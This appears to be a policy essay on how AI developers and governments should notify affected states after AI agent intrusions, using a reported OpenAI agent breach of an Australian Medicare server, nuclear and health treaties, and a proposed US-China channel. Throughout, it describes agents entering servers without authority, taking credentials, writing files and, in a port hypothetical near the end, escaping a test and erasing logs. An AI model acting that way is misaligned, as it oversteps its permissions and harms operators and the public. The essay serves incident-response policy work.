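The first alert is short enough to read over the telephone, and the hospital can act on it without knowing anything about AI. It would be marked amber, and the hospital would be allowed to share it with the booking software's supplier. The government's copy would leave out the list of patients. The developer would send other AI companies a message marked green that described the failure and the account used, and would publish a summary marked clear once the hospital had replaced its passwords. If the hospital were in the EU and the incident counted as significant, the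 alert would start the hospital's own 24-hour deadline under NIS2.

A correction should not wait for a deadline. In the case of the twelfth appointment, the developer telephoned on 15 March, more than three weeks before the final report, so the hospital could still contact the patient.

The developer left the network fault in place for the 200 repeat tests to see whether the model would break in again. It never did, which is encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level the true rate of break-ins could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a thousand similar runs could lead to about 15 more intrusions if the network setting failed again. The final report should give the hospital that figure and should not say that the model is fixed.

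## What should an affected state be told, and by whom?

A government that learns of an AI intrusion must decide whether to disconnect the system, which passwords and keys to replace, whether to warn citizens, what evidence to preserve, and whether to treat the event as hostile. It must make most of these decisions within a day. The first notice should contain what officials need to make them all, and everything else can wait for later reports.

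### From the decisions to the notice

Officials need to know which system the agent entered and whether it is still active there before they decide whether to disconnect that system. Disconnecting it would shut out the agent, but also everyone who depends on the system. Few people would miss a statistics portal for a week, but taking down an ambulance dispatch network could do more harm than the agent did. The developer can confirm that it has ended the agent's run, but usually only the system's operator can confirm that the agent's route into the system is closed.

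The operator needs to know which credentials the agent took so that it can replace them. If the developer can't say, the operator has to assume the agent took every password and key stored on the server.

An affected state needs to know whether the agent read or changed people's records, because the public warning depends on it. People whose records the agent read may need to watch for fraud. Changed records can be more urgent, because a doctor might act on a false entry the same day. The state also needs to know how thoroughly the developer investigated, because it will lose trust if it repeats the developer's reassurance and later has to withdraw it.

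Many systems delete old logs automatically, which can destroy evidence. Suppose the Medicare portal kept its logs for 90 days. It would have deleted the entries for 19 June on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and five days before Services Australia asked the company for details. An official who knew the date and time of the incident could have stopped the deletion before anyone understood the rest of what had happened.

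The decision with the highest stakes is whether to treat the incident as hostile. To the victim, an accident by an American company's AI agent and an operation by an American spy agency can look alike. An admission from the developer helps if the government can check it, for instance against the name of a file the agent left on the server. Even a confirmed admission doesn't prove that nobody told the agent to break in, so the government should also ask for the wording of the agent's task and the full logs.

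| Field in the minimum notice | Decision it helps with | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems touched | Disconnecting | The name and address of each system |
| Time window | Preserving evidence | First and last known activity, with the time zone |
| Data read or changed | Warning citizens, replacing credentials | Types and numbers of records, with credentials on a separate line |
| Technical traces | Preserving evidence, judging hostility | Network addresses, account names and file names |
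| Whether the activity has stopped | Disconnecting | When the run ended, and whether similar runs continue |
| What is unknown | All of them | Logs that nobody has searched yet, and open questions |
| A person to call | All of them | A name, and a number that somebody answers at night |

A developer should send this notice even if it has to write "unknown" in every field except the first and last.

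The government's copy should also list every other body in the country that the developer's agents reached. OpenAI's agents had reached both federal and state services in Australia, and no single agency could have seen that from its own logs. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned to use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear about an incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

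### The nuclear convention

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets out what one state owes another after an accident. It applies when a reactor, fuel plant, waste store or similar activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country with jurisdiction or control over the facility has the duty to notify.

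That country must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the states that are or may be physically affected. This first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA then informs its members and any other state that may be affected.

The country must promptly follow up with whatever it knows that could help the others limit the consequences. The convention lists the contents:

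- the time, location and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity, composition and height
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast its path
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
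- how the release is likely to behave over time

It must also send updates and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer an affected country's questions promptly. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

Much of this would transfer well to AI. The duty covers states that *may* be affected, so it applies before harm is proven, and the sender may give an assumed cause. For AI, the forecast would cover whether similar agents are still running and what they can reach.

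But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and in practice the country that has the accident first judges whether its neighbours need to know. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

Few nuclear accidents have crossed borders, so there is little evidence of how well the convention works. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan was in contact with the IAEA, but within a week the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for faster and more detailed information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no country reported a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, with Russia's Mayak nuclear plant as the likely source. Russia denied that the material came from Mayak. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to threaten health, so Russia could have argued that the convention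 imposed no duty even if Mayak was the source.

Europe learned of the Chernobyl accident before Moscow announced it, because workers in Sweden detected the radiation two days after the explosion. An AI agent that enters a server triggers no such alarm in other countries, and Services Australia noticed nothing for twelve weeks. A developer that stays silent is therefore much less likely to be found out than a reactor's owner. The developer's home state may not know either, whereas a nuclear regulator usually hears from the plants it licenses. Since an agent can enter a server anywhere, nobody can list the affected states beforehand.

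### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations offer a better test for deciding which events to report. A country should assess an urgent event within 48 hours by asking whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It then has to keep sending details such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

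An adapted version of this test would have caught the Medicare breach, which California's law would have missed. The impact was not obviously serious, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But the breach was certainly unexpected, and the same failure could easily have reached other countries, so the answer to two of the test's questions would have been yes. The test would need tightening over time, because almost any agent intrusion counted as unusual in 2026 but may not for much longer.

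Countries report smallpox and a few other diseases without first working through the questions, and Gomez and colleagues treat this as the precedent for AI alerts before any harm is confirmed. They consider such an alert justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage it causes. Theft of a model's weights could meet all three conditions. The last condition is the only one the Medicare breach clearly meets. These conditions therefore suit an international alarm better than a notice to one victim, who needs to be told even when the harm is small and reversible.

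WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as news stories, but it must first try to verify them with the country concerned, which has 24 hours to acknowledge the request. If the country refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. If an equivalent international body for AI had existed in July, Hugging Face could have given it the name of the intruder's storage account, and the body could have asked every government with a large AI developer whether the account belonged to one of its companies.

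Under the regulations, WHO confidentially sends countries the information they need to respond. It does not normally make one country's report generally available to the others until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, found that control measures are unlikely to work, or concluded that international controls are needed immediately. These limits encourage countries that fear travel bans to report frankly. Similar limits would be reasonable for lessons from AI near misses, but a country shouldn't have to wait for any such condition to be told that an agent has entered its own server.

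Covid-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 WHO picked up public reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the procedures for notification and declaration were much too slow. It thought WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier. It also found that many countries wasted February 2020 by waiting to see what would happen, so faster notice would have fixed only part of the problem. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about possible pandemics without a government's approval.

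Countries also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. A developer will likewise become wary of reporting if its early notice brings bad publicity that slower rivals avoid.

The largest difference between outbreaks and AI incidents is who knows about them. In an outbreak, the country with the patients is also the one that has to report. Copying that rule unchanged for AI would put the duty to report on the victim, as China's cyber rules do, but the victim may not have noticed the incident.

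### Which route should the notice take?

A developer has the logs, so it can send a notice the same day and answer questions. But a stranger's email claiming that an AI has broken into a ministry looks much like a scam. The developer is also reporting its own failure, which its leaders may not know about. Kwon told the inquiry that Sam Altman didn't know about the Medicare breach when he met Richard Marles in early September, although others in the company did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

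A notice from the home state is easier to believe, particularly if the affected state suspects an attack, but another office has to read it, approve it and send it on. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare flaw to Washington first, American officials would have known of an open route into another government's server before that government did. Nathaniel Moran's House bill would let the Commerce Department pass such reports to intelligence agencies. Australia, a close ally, might not mind, but many other countries would. A home state should therefore never receive the description of an open flaw before the affected state does.

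An international body could keep a single list of contacts, translate alerts and ask a home state awkward questions. The IAEA and WHO do much of this in their own fields. No organisation does it for AI, and creating one would take years. Members might also be reluctant to send details of an unfixed flaw to a body that includes their rivals.

For now, the developer should notify the operator and the affected state's contact at the same time. The developer's home state should get a copy that omits the method of entry, and should confirm to the affected state within a day that the notice is genuine. If an international body were created, it could relay notices to countries the developer had failed to reach. One objection is that a developer could cause diplomatic trouble by writing to a foreign government on its own. If the two states are rivals, their governments may well insist on carrying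 the message themselves, but the operator would still need its copy immediately.

### Incidents in many countries

Information Age reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving agents that did things their users hadn't intended. Each organisation sees only its own case. When a developer sends a batch of notifications like this, each government should get a list of the affected organisations on its territory and the number of other countries involved. The developer need not name those countries.

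When several states are affected, those where an incident is still going on should be told first, followed by those where credentials were stolen or records changed. A developer will be tempted to start with its largest markets or whichever government is already angry, and a written order of priority would make that harder.

Publicity is harder to coordinate. According to Information Age, documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. With ten affected states, any one of them could publish first and expose the rest. The governments could agree on an announcement time, at most a few days ahead, as long as this doesn't delay the notices to operators.

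A state with few technical staff may have nobody who can search for the traces it is told about, even if the list is perfect. The developer should keep an engineer available by phone while local staff search. It should also pay for help from an independent firm chosen by the government, because the developer's own engineers have an interest in finding little. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of old runs, so a week of outside help for a small ministry would be a modest extra expense.

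Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, because criminals can use agents too. But as a response to an accident, it makes the victim pay for the developer's mistake, which the poorest countries can least afford to do.

### How sure should the sender be?

Singapore wants details of incidents immediately so that governments can understand events in real time, while OpenAI gives notice once it is confident that an incident has occurred. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 October that the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline. He also said that governments should choose their own deadlines within common standards.

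How far apart these positions are depends on whether the company must be confident only that its agent entered the system, or also about everything the agent did there. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but Kwon told the inquiry that the company then held back because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". Lehane's rule would have required a notice in mid-August under the first reading, while the second would have allowed OpenAI to wait as it did. Nine days before Lehane spoke, Kwon had drawn the lesson that even partial information is worth sending, which supports the first reading. Singapore should get written confirmation that the first reading applies.

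There is a case for some checking before a notice goes out. In OpenAI's review of old runs, AI flags material for people to examine, and some of those flags will be wrong. If the company forwarded every flag, a small agency could spend its week on false alarms or shut down a service unnecessarily.

A simple calculation gives the certainty needed to justify a warning. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicion is correct, *L* the loss that an early warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm a false alarm would cause. A warning is worth sending when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*).

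In a hypothetical case, checking the logs costs an agency $20,000, and early news of a stolen password would save it a net $1 million. The developer should send a warning once the probability of a theft passes about 2%. If the agency's only safe response were to close a payments system at a cost of $500,000, the threshold would rise to about 33% for the same net saving. So when the evidence is early and doubtful, the developer should ask only for cheap precautions, such as keeping logs and watching an account, and should have better evidence before asking the agency to shut something down.

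The affected state bears most of the harm from both false alarms and late warnings. The developer mainly risks embarrassment, which it avoids if it has told nobody and the suspicion turns out to be wrong. A developer left to decide for itself will therefore wait too long, which is a strong reason for governments to set the threshold for notification.

Lehane is probably right that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear anything. Governments could state their preference when they register a contact. If a government hasn't stated one, the default should be immediate notice, because late notice loses weeks that the government can't recover, and a government that prefers to wait can set an early message aside until the analysis arrives. When an incident affects several countries, the one that wants the earliest notice will in practice determine when all of them find out, because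 news travels between governments.

### What Australia has obtained so far

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to disclose breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard as it went along, and that a law could supply one. It is easy for a company to welcome a law that nobody has drafted, but both will find it harder to oppose mandatory disclosure in principle later.

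In mid-October, OpenAI was working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. Neither side appears to have published a draft by early December, so it is unclear what deadline the protocols would set or whether OpenAI would write to the affected agency, the national government or both. Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response.

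The firmest commitment came on 10 November, in the Australian government's response to the rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue, although the recommendation is only that the government consider such a duty. According to Bot Mutiny, rapid notification of the government is one of six obligations under consideration, and a bill should reach parliament in 2027. The government has not released the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell what deadline the evidence would support.

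The parliamentary committee's final report has 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the recommendations would also extend Australia's "limited use" protections. Regulators could not penalise a company based on what it was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The rapid review also recommended that the government explore these protections, for near misses as well as incidents.

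But the review also recommends that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. A company facing prosecution will be less willing to tell the authorities where to look, whatever protection its notice has. Parliament could reduce this disincentive by letting courts count a prompt and complete notice as one of those reasonable steps. That would give the company a reason to notify the authorities early even when its lawyers were worried.

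None of these proposals is law yet. A duty to notify Canberra also wouldn't ensure that Australia's state governments were warned. Some of the services that OpenAI's agents reached belong to Victoria and New South Wales, so either a federal official would have to pass the warning on or the developer would have to notify the states as well.

### The Medicare breach, field by field

The table below compares the minimum notice with what OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. The second column uses Information Age's quotations from the email and its account of the accompanying offer. The third uses the tabled documents and OpenAI's later statement, as relayed by IT-Online.

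| Field | Email of 10 September | What emerged later | What the public record does not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems touched | A server that accepted instructions through a public reporting interface | The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service; OpenAI also listed three other Australian bodies, and later a fifth service | Whether the agent could have reached other systems from that server |
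| Time window | None in the quoted passages | Around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time | The exact first and last times |
| Data read or changed | Parts of program files and settings, and a list of files; a small test file created; no evidence of access to credentials or personal information | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics retrieved; files written | Which credentials, how many files, and whether the agent used the credentials |
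| Technical traces | An offer of "supporting evidence" | No list of traces made public | What OpenAI handed over, and when |
| Whether the activity has stopped | No evidence of "ongoing access" | No sign of a later visit in the published accounts | When the run ended, and whether other runs used the same flaw |
| What is unknown | No list of open questions in the quoted passages | The statement about credentials was wrong | Which logs OpenAI had searched by 10 September |
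| A person to call | An offer from OpenAI's security team to brief the agency | Services Australia asked for details on 22 September | Whether the email gave a name and telephone number |

The email explained reasonably well how the agent got in, which is what someone repairing software wants to know. Its answer about credentials was the worst part, and leaving that blank would have been safer.

It isn't clear how that mistake happened. OpenAI's internal August write-up could show whether the company already knew about the credentials, but it does not appear to be public. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI used AI to help write the email, so the mistake could have been made during drafting. If so, a separate line for credentials would at least have prompted someone to check the answer against the logs.

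Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agency might also have missed a criminal who used the same flaw during those 88 days, and the public record does not show whether anyone else used it.

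## Can the United States and China run a shared incident channel?

Australian officials do not appear to have mistaken the Medicare intrusion for an American attack. Australia is an ally, and OpenAI had admitted what happened. Chinese officials who found an American company's agent in a ministry's server would immediately have to consider whether it was an attack, and so would American officials who found a Chinese agent. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such cases. By early December, they did not appear to have published what would trigger its use, which desk would staff it or what number to call.

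### What the two governments agreed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident notification system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit. The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

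The White House released its account of the summit late on 25 September. It announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two results. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry's text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, still uses "AI".

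China's Commerce Ministry added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue as part of the trade consultations they already run, and the two held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Neither government's text defines an incident, and the descriptions have shifted.

| Date | Origin of the wording | What the channel would cover |
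|---|---|---|
| 20 September | American proposal | AI incidents that could threaten national security |
| 25 September | White House fact sheet | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Chinese announcement | "AI-related incidents" |
| 10 November | Speech by Bessent | Serious incidents |

The two September texts would cover an American AI agent copying a few files from a Chinese statistics server. The original proposal probably wouldn't, and an official could argue either way under Bessent's later wording.

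People who follow the talks also disagree about what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare one would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

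A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can't be on call overnight, and neither government appears to have named anyone below them to do it. The texts also don't specify how companies would report incidents into the channel. Emil Michael, a US defence under secretary, is building the system that developers are to use to warn the government, while Bessent's department leads the talks with China. An alert from an American developer might therefore have to pass from Michael's staff to the Treasury, then to He's office, then to a Chinese regulator, and finally to whoever runs the damaged network. Each handover needs a named person, or the message could sit in an inbox as OpenAI's did.

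### November: a speech, a summit and little text

On 10 November Bessent told a New York audience that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that he promised no limits on the technology.

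Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to explore an incident-notification mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. The wording is the newspaper's, but neither government published anything in Shenzhen that contradicts it.

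The firmest claim to come out of the Shenzhen talks was Bessent's statement to CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten understanding may be enough for leaders, but an incident channel needs written procedures so that a duty officer can look up what to send and to whom.

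United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. No account of that session seems to have appeared by early December. The presidents will probably meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that a key measure of success is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. By that measure, a one-page agreement that states which incidents require a call and gives a telephone number for each side would be worth more than another joint statement.

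The two governments may also turn to another subject before the channel exists. In the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That is a bigger subject than a contact list, and officials with a few days of talks a year could easily spend them all on it.

### A design from outside government

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had outlined a channel before the September agreement. In a preview of that work, Karson and Koh propose a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and because fewer parties need less coordination and bring fewer competing agendas. Participation would be voluntary. The channel would carry technical facts and commit neither side to anything else. Civilian agencies would run it and exchange routine messages between emergencies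 to keep it working. Both governments would formally recognise it, with provision for renewal, and could admit other countries later.

They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The Medicare intrusion would not have met this high threshold.

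Three tiers would determine when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, although Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a regulatory duty. The tiers could also make the high threshold less restrictive. If the two governments routinely shared news of smaller intrusions, they would use the channel regularly and learn what an honest message from the other looks like. The number of notices OpenAI sent in 2026 suggests they would have plenty to share.

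Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the nuclear centre, manage the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with developers. A director from State and a deputy from CAISI could run an "AI Risk Reduction Center". China's Foreign Ministry would be the natural counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The CAC could take the lead instead, since it has the expertise and access to the top leadership.

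The September agreement did not give the lead to any of these four bodies. Bessent and He could still assign the daily work to them, and probably should. Both men have the authority to get a channel approved, but they also negotiate tariffs, and a duty officer who reports to a trade negotiator has an extra reason to ask permission before sending bad news.

The channel in the IAPS design would handle accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals, but not clearly adversarial acts that one side attributes to the other state. It would not be a place to argue about attribution. This exclusion is hard to apply because nobody knows in the first hours which kind of event has occurred, and the recipient wants the message mainly because it may help answer that question. The exclusion can only mean that the sender gives facts and the recipient draws its conclusions outside the channel.

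### What the Cold War agreements did

Christian Ruhl, the risk researcher who proposed a text line for acknowledgements, based his 2024 argument on two older agreements between Washington and Moscow. The first is the June 1963 memorandum that created the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It set up a teleprinter link for use "in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum listed no triggering events and did not require either government to send a message.

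Those came eight years later, in the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create the same risk, and to give advance notice of any missile launch that would extend beyond its territory in the other's direction. Either could ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the hotline.

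Most of this has an equivalent in AI. An agent that acts without authority corresponds to the unauthorised incident, stopping its run corresponds to making the weapon harmless, and a monitoring alarm that nobody can explain corresponds to the unidentified object. The right to ask questions may be the most useful clause, because in 2026 the victim sometimes knew about an incident first.

The history also shows that two hostile governments can open a line before they agree on what to use it for. The September agreement promises about as much as the 1963 memorandum did, except for the equipment. But the comparison fails in one important way, because the two governments owned, counted and guarded their nuclear weapons, while most AI agents belong to companies. Those companies run them in enormous numbers, and a government may not know that one has escaped.

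### Would either government have anything to send?

Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two commentators on the proposal, object that neither government yet receives the information it would have to pass on. Triolo similarly argues that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

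They are largely right about the United States, where the federal bills have not passed and reporting is still voluntary. China is different because its network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours. Beijing should therefore learn fairly quickly when an agent damages a network in China, but the rule doesn't oblige a Chinese developer to report what its agent has done to a network abroad. So China may be better able to ask whether an agent came from the United States than to answer when Washington asks whether one came from China.

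Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped and that poor visibility on either side could cause confusion. But they argue that the risks are advancing quickly and a bilateral channel takes time to build, so waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long. The two tasks can also help each other, since a government that has promised to answer a rival's questions has a reason to demand faster answers from its own companies.

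Their reply gives good reason to open the line now, but much less reason to trust it yet, because an official who takes silence to mean that no company had an accident could make a serious mistake.

### Leaks, concessions and silence

A country that sends a notice reveals something about its own technology. If Washington tells Beijing that an agent got from a sealed test to a railway's control system in 40 minutes, Chinese engineers learn what American models can do. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

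How much a notice gives away depends on where the incident happened. If the agent entered a network in the recipient's country, the recipient can find most of the same facts in its own logs, and the notice only saves it time. A notice about an incident in the sender's own country or a third country gives away more, so the sender could reasonably limit it to the type of failure and the identifiers that others should search for.

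American officials also fear that China would demand something in return for taking part, as Karson and Koh say it has done with earlier bilateral mechanisms. Karson and Koh respond that neither side will demand concessions if both see roughly equal danger. As evidence of China's concern, they cite Xi's repeated calls for risk warning and emergency response, and a 2025 national emergency plan that places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They think Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, shifted the American administration's view.

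A chip dispute in November was a small test of the AI talks, and it did not stop them. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Two days after that, Xi still told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

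But another dispute could still disrupt the talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip rule, so Bessent's department writes chip restrictions while he negotiates the channel. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, a channel within the trade consultations could collapse too, which is a practical reason to move the duty desks out of those consultations early.

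The other side may still not answer, which is the oldest problem with US-China hotlines. Civilian hosts and routine traffic should help, but a leader could order the hosts not to reply. A narrow technical channel is also poorly suited to the gravest incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A message to leaders is political even if its wording is technical, and the governments would need a separate route for it.

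### The countries left out

A channel between only the United States and China would have provided no useful information in June, when an American company's agent entered an Australian server. Beijing might even have learned of the intrusion before Canberra. Agents may damage systems in any country, and most of the affected countries would have neither a leading AI developer nor a seat in the dialogue.

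One argument for a wider system modelled on the health regulations is that it would avoid the need for many separate agreements. The United States and China would together need 383 to cover each other and the other 191 members of the United Nations. With a shared list, each country registers one contact. A suspicious recipient might also find a notice checked by a central body easier to believe than one from a rival.

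China says it wants something broader than dialogue with Washington. Asked whether that dialogue would be enough for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China upholds the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A contact list isn't regulation, but Washington would be hard to persuade to accept a UN body that asks American companies difficult questions. China's support is also untested, since such a body would question Chinese companies too.

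A global system would take years to build. Two nuclear powers can address the danger that one mistakes the other's accident for an attack without other states, and they should not wait for them. Cold War agreements followed roughly this order, with bilateral ones first. The Soviet Union made similar accident agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977, and the wider convention on nuclear accidents came only in 1986, after Chernobyl.

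The two governments could avoid part of that delay by adding one clause. It would require either government, on learning that an agent from its territory had entered a system in a third country, to tell that country directly and at once. They could also publish their message form, so that Australia or Kenya could use the same fields without joining the channel. Karson and Koh's design leaves room for more members later, but countries affected before they join also need a commitment that they will be told.

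### One message, worked through

In November the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Beijing or Washington, if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times later quoted his question.

An American developer is testing whether an agent can plan deliveries for a simulated port. The agent reaches the internet, finds the real scheduling network of a container port in eastern China, and logs in with a stolen password at 02:04 on a Thursday. It rearranges the queue, and the cranes stop. By 05:00 the port's engineers have traced the commands to a rented server in the United States and found that the intruder had erased some of its tracks. To the people at the port, in a week when the news is about chip restrictions, this looks like sabotage.

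The developer notices the incident at 06:00 and stops the agent ten minutes later. At 07:15 the American desk sends a notice to its Chinese counterpart, and the developer separately sends a copy to the port.

| Line in the notice | What China can check | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the account "ops7" from 02:04 to 06:10 | The port's login records | Whether somebody chose the time |
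| It left a file called "queue_b" and erased 40 minutes of records | The file, and backups of the records | Whether it erased them to hide an operation |
| The company stopped the run and paused 60 similar ones | Whether traffic from the listed addresses has ended | Whether other copies are running from other addresses |
| The agent was taking a test with a simulated port | Very little, from inside China | Whether the test existed |
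| No government agency gave it the task | Nothing | All of it |

The lines in the notice that the port can check are the ones that help it reopen. They also show that the sender has the agent's records and was willing to admit responsibility within about an hour of finding out. They don't show what anyone intended, because an intelligence service that had used a company's agent as cover would have the same records and could write the same notice.

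Officials in Beijing should give the notice less weight the more often they think Washington would lie. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that such an event is an accident. They believe Washington would report 80% of real accidents and send a false notice after 10% of its deliberate operations. In 100 such events, the 20 accidents produce 16 notices and the 80 operations produce 8. So 16 of the 24 notices are honest, and a notice raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 67%. If the officials instead think Washington would send a false notice after 40% of its operations, 32 notices are false and 16 are honest, so a notice raises the chance only to 33%.

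By the same numbers, a channel that works well also creates a danger. Under the more trusting assumptions, 4 accidents and 72 operations produce no notice, so if the cranes stop and no message comes, the chance of an accident falls from 20% to about 5%. Without a channel, Beijing could have inferred nothing from silence. Yet the most likely reason for silence after an accident is that the developer hasn't noticed what its agent did, as OpenAI hadn't for eight weeks in the Medicare case.

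Both governments should therefore state in writing that the other side's silence is not evidence of anything until it has had a chance to search, and should allow the victim to send the first message. At 05:00 the Chinese desk could send the server's address and the account name and ask whether an American company recognised them. CAISI could ask the large developers the same night. Even the reply "we are looking, and will write again at 09:00" would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before retaliating.

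The sender can also make a false notice harder to fake. With the first notice, the developer could send a digital fingerprint of the agent's complete log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. An expert whom both sides accept could later use the code to check whether anyone has edited the log since 07:15. The code can't rule out earlier edits, so the expert would need the network records as well. An intelligence service that wanted to pass off its work as an accident would have to prepare a false log and matching network records in advance.

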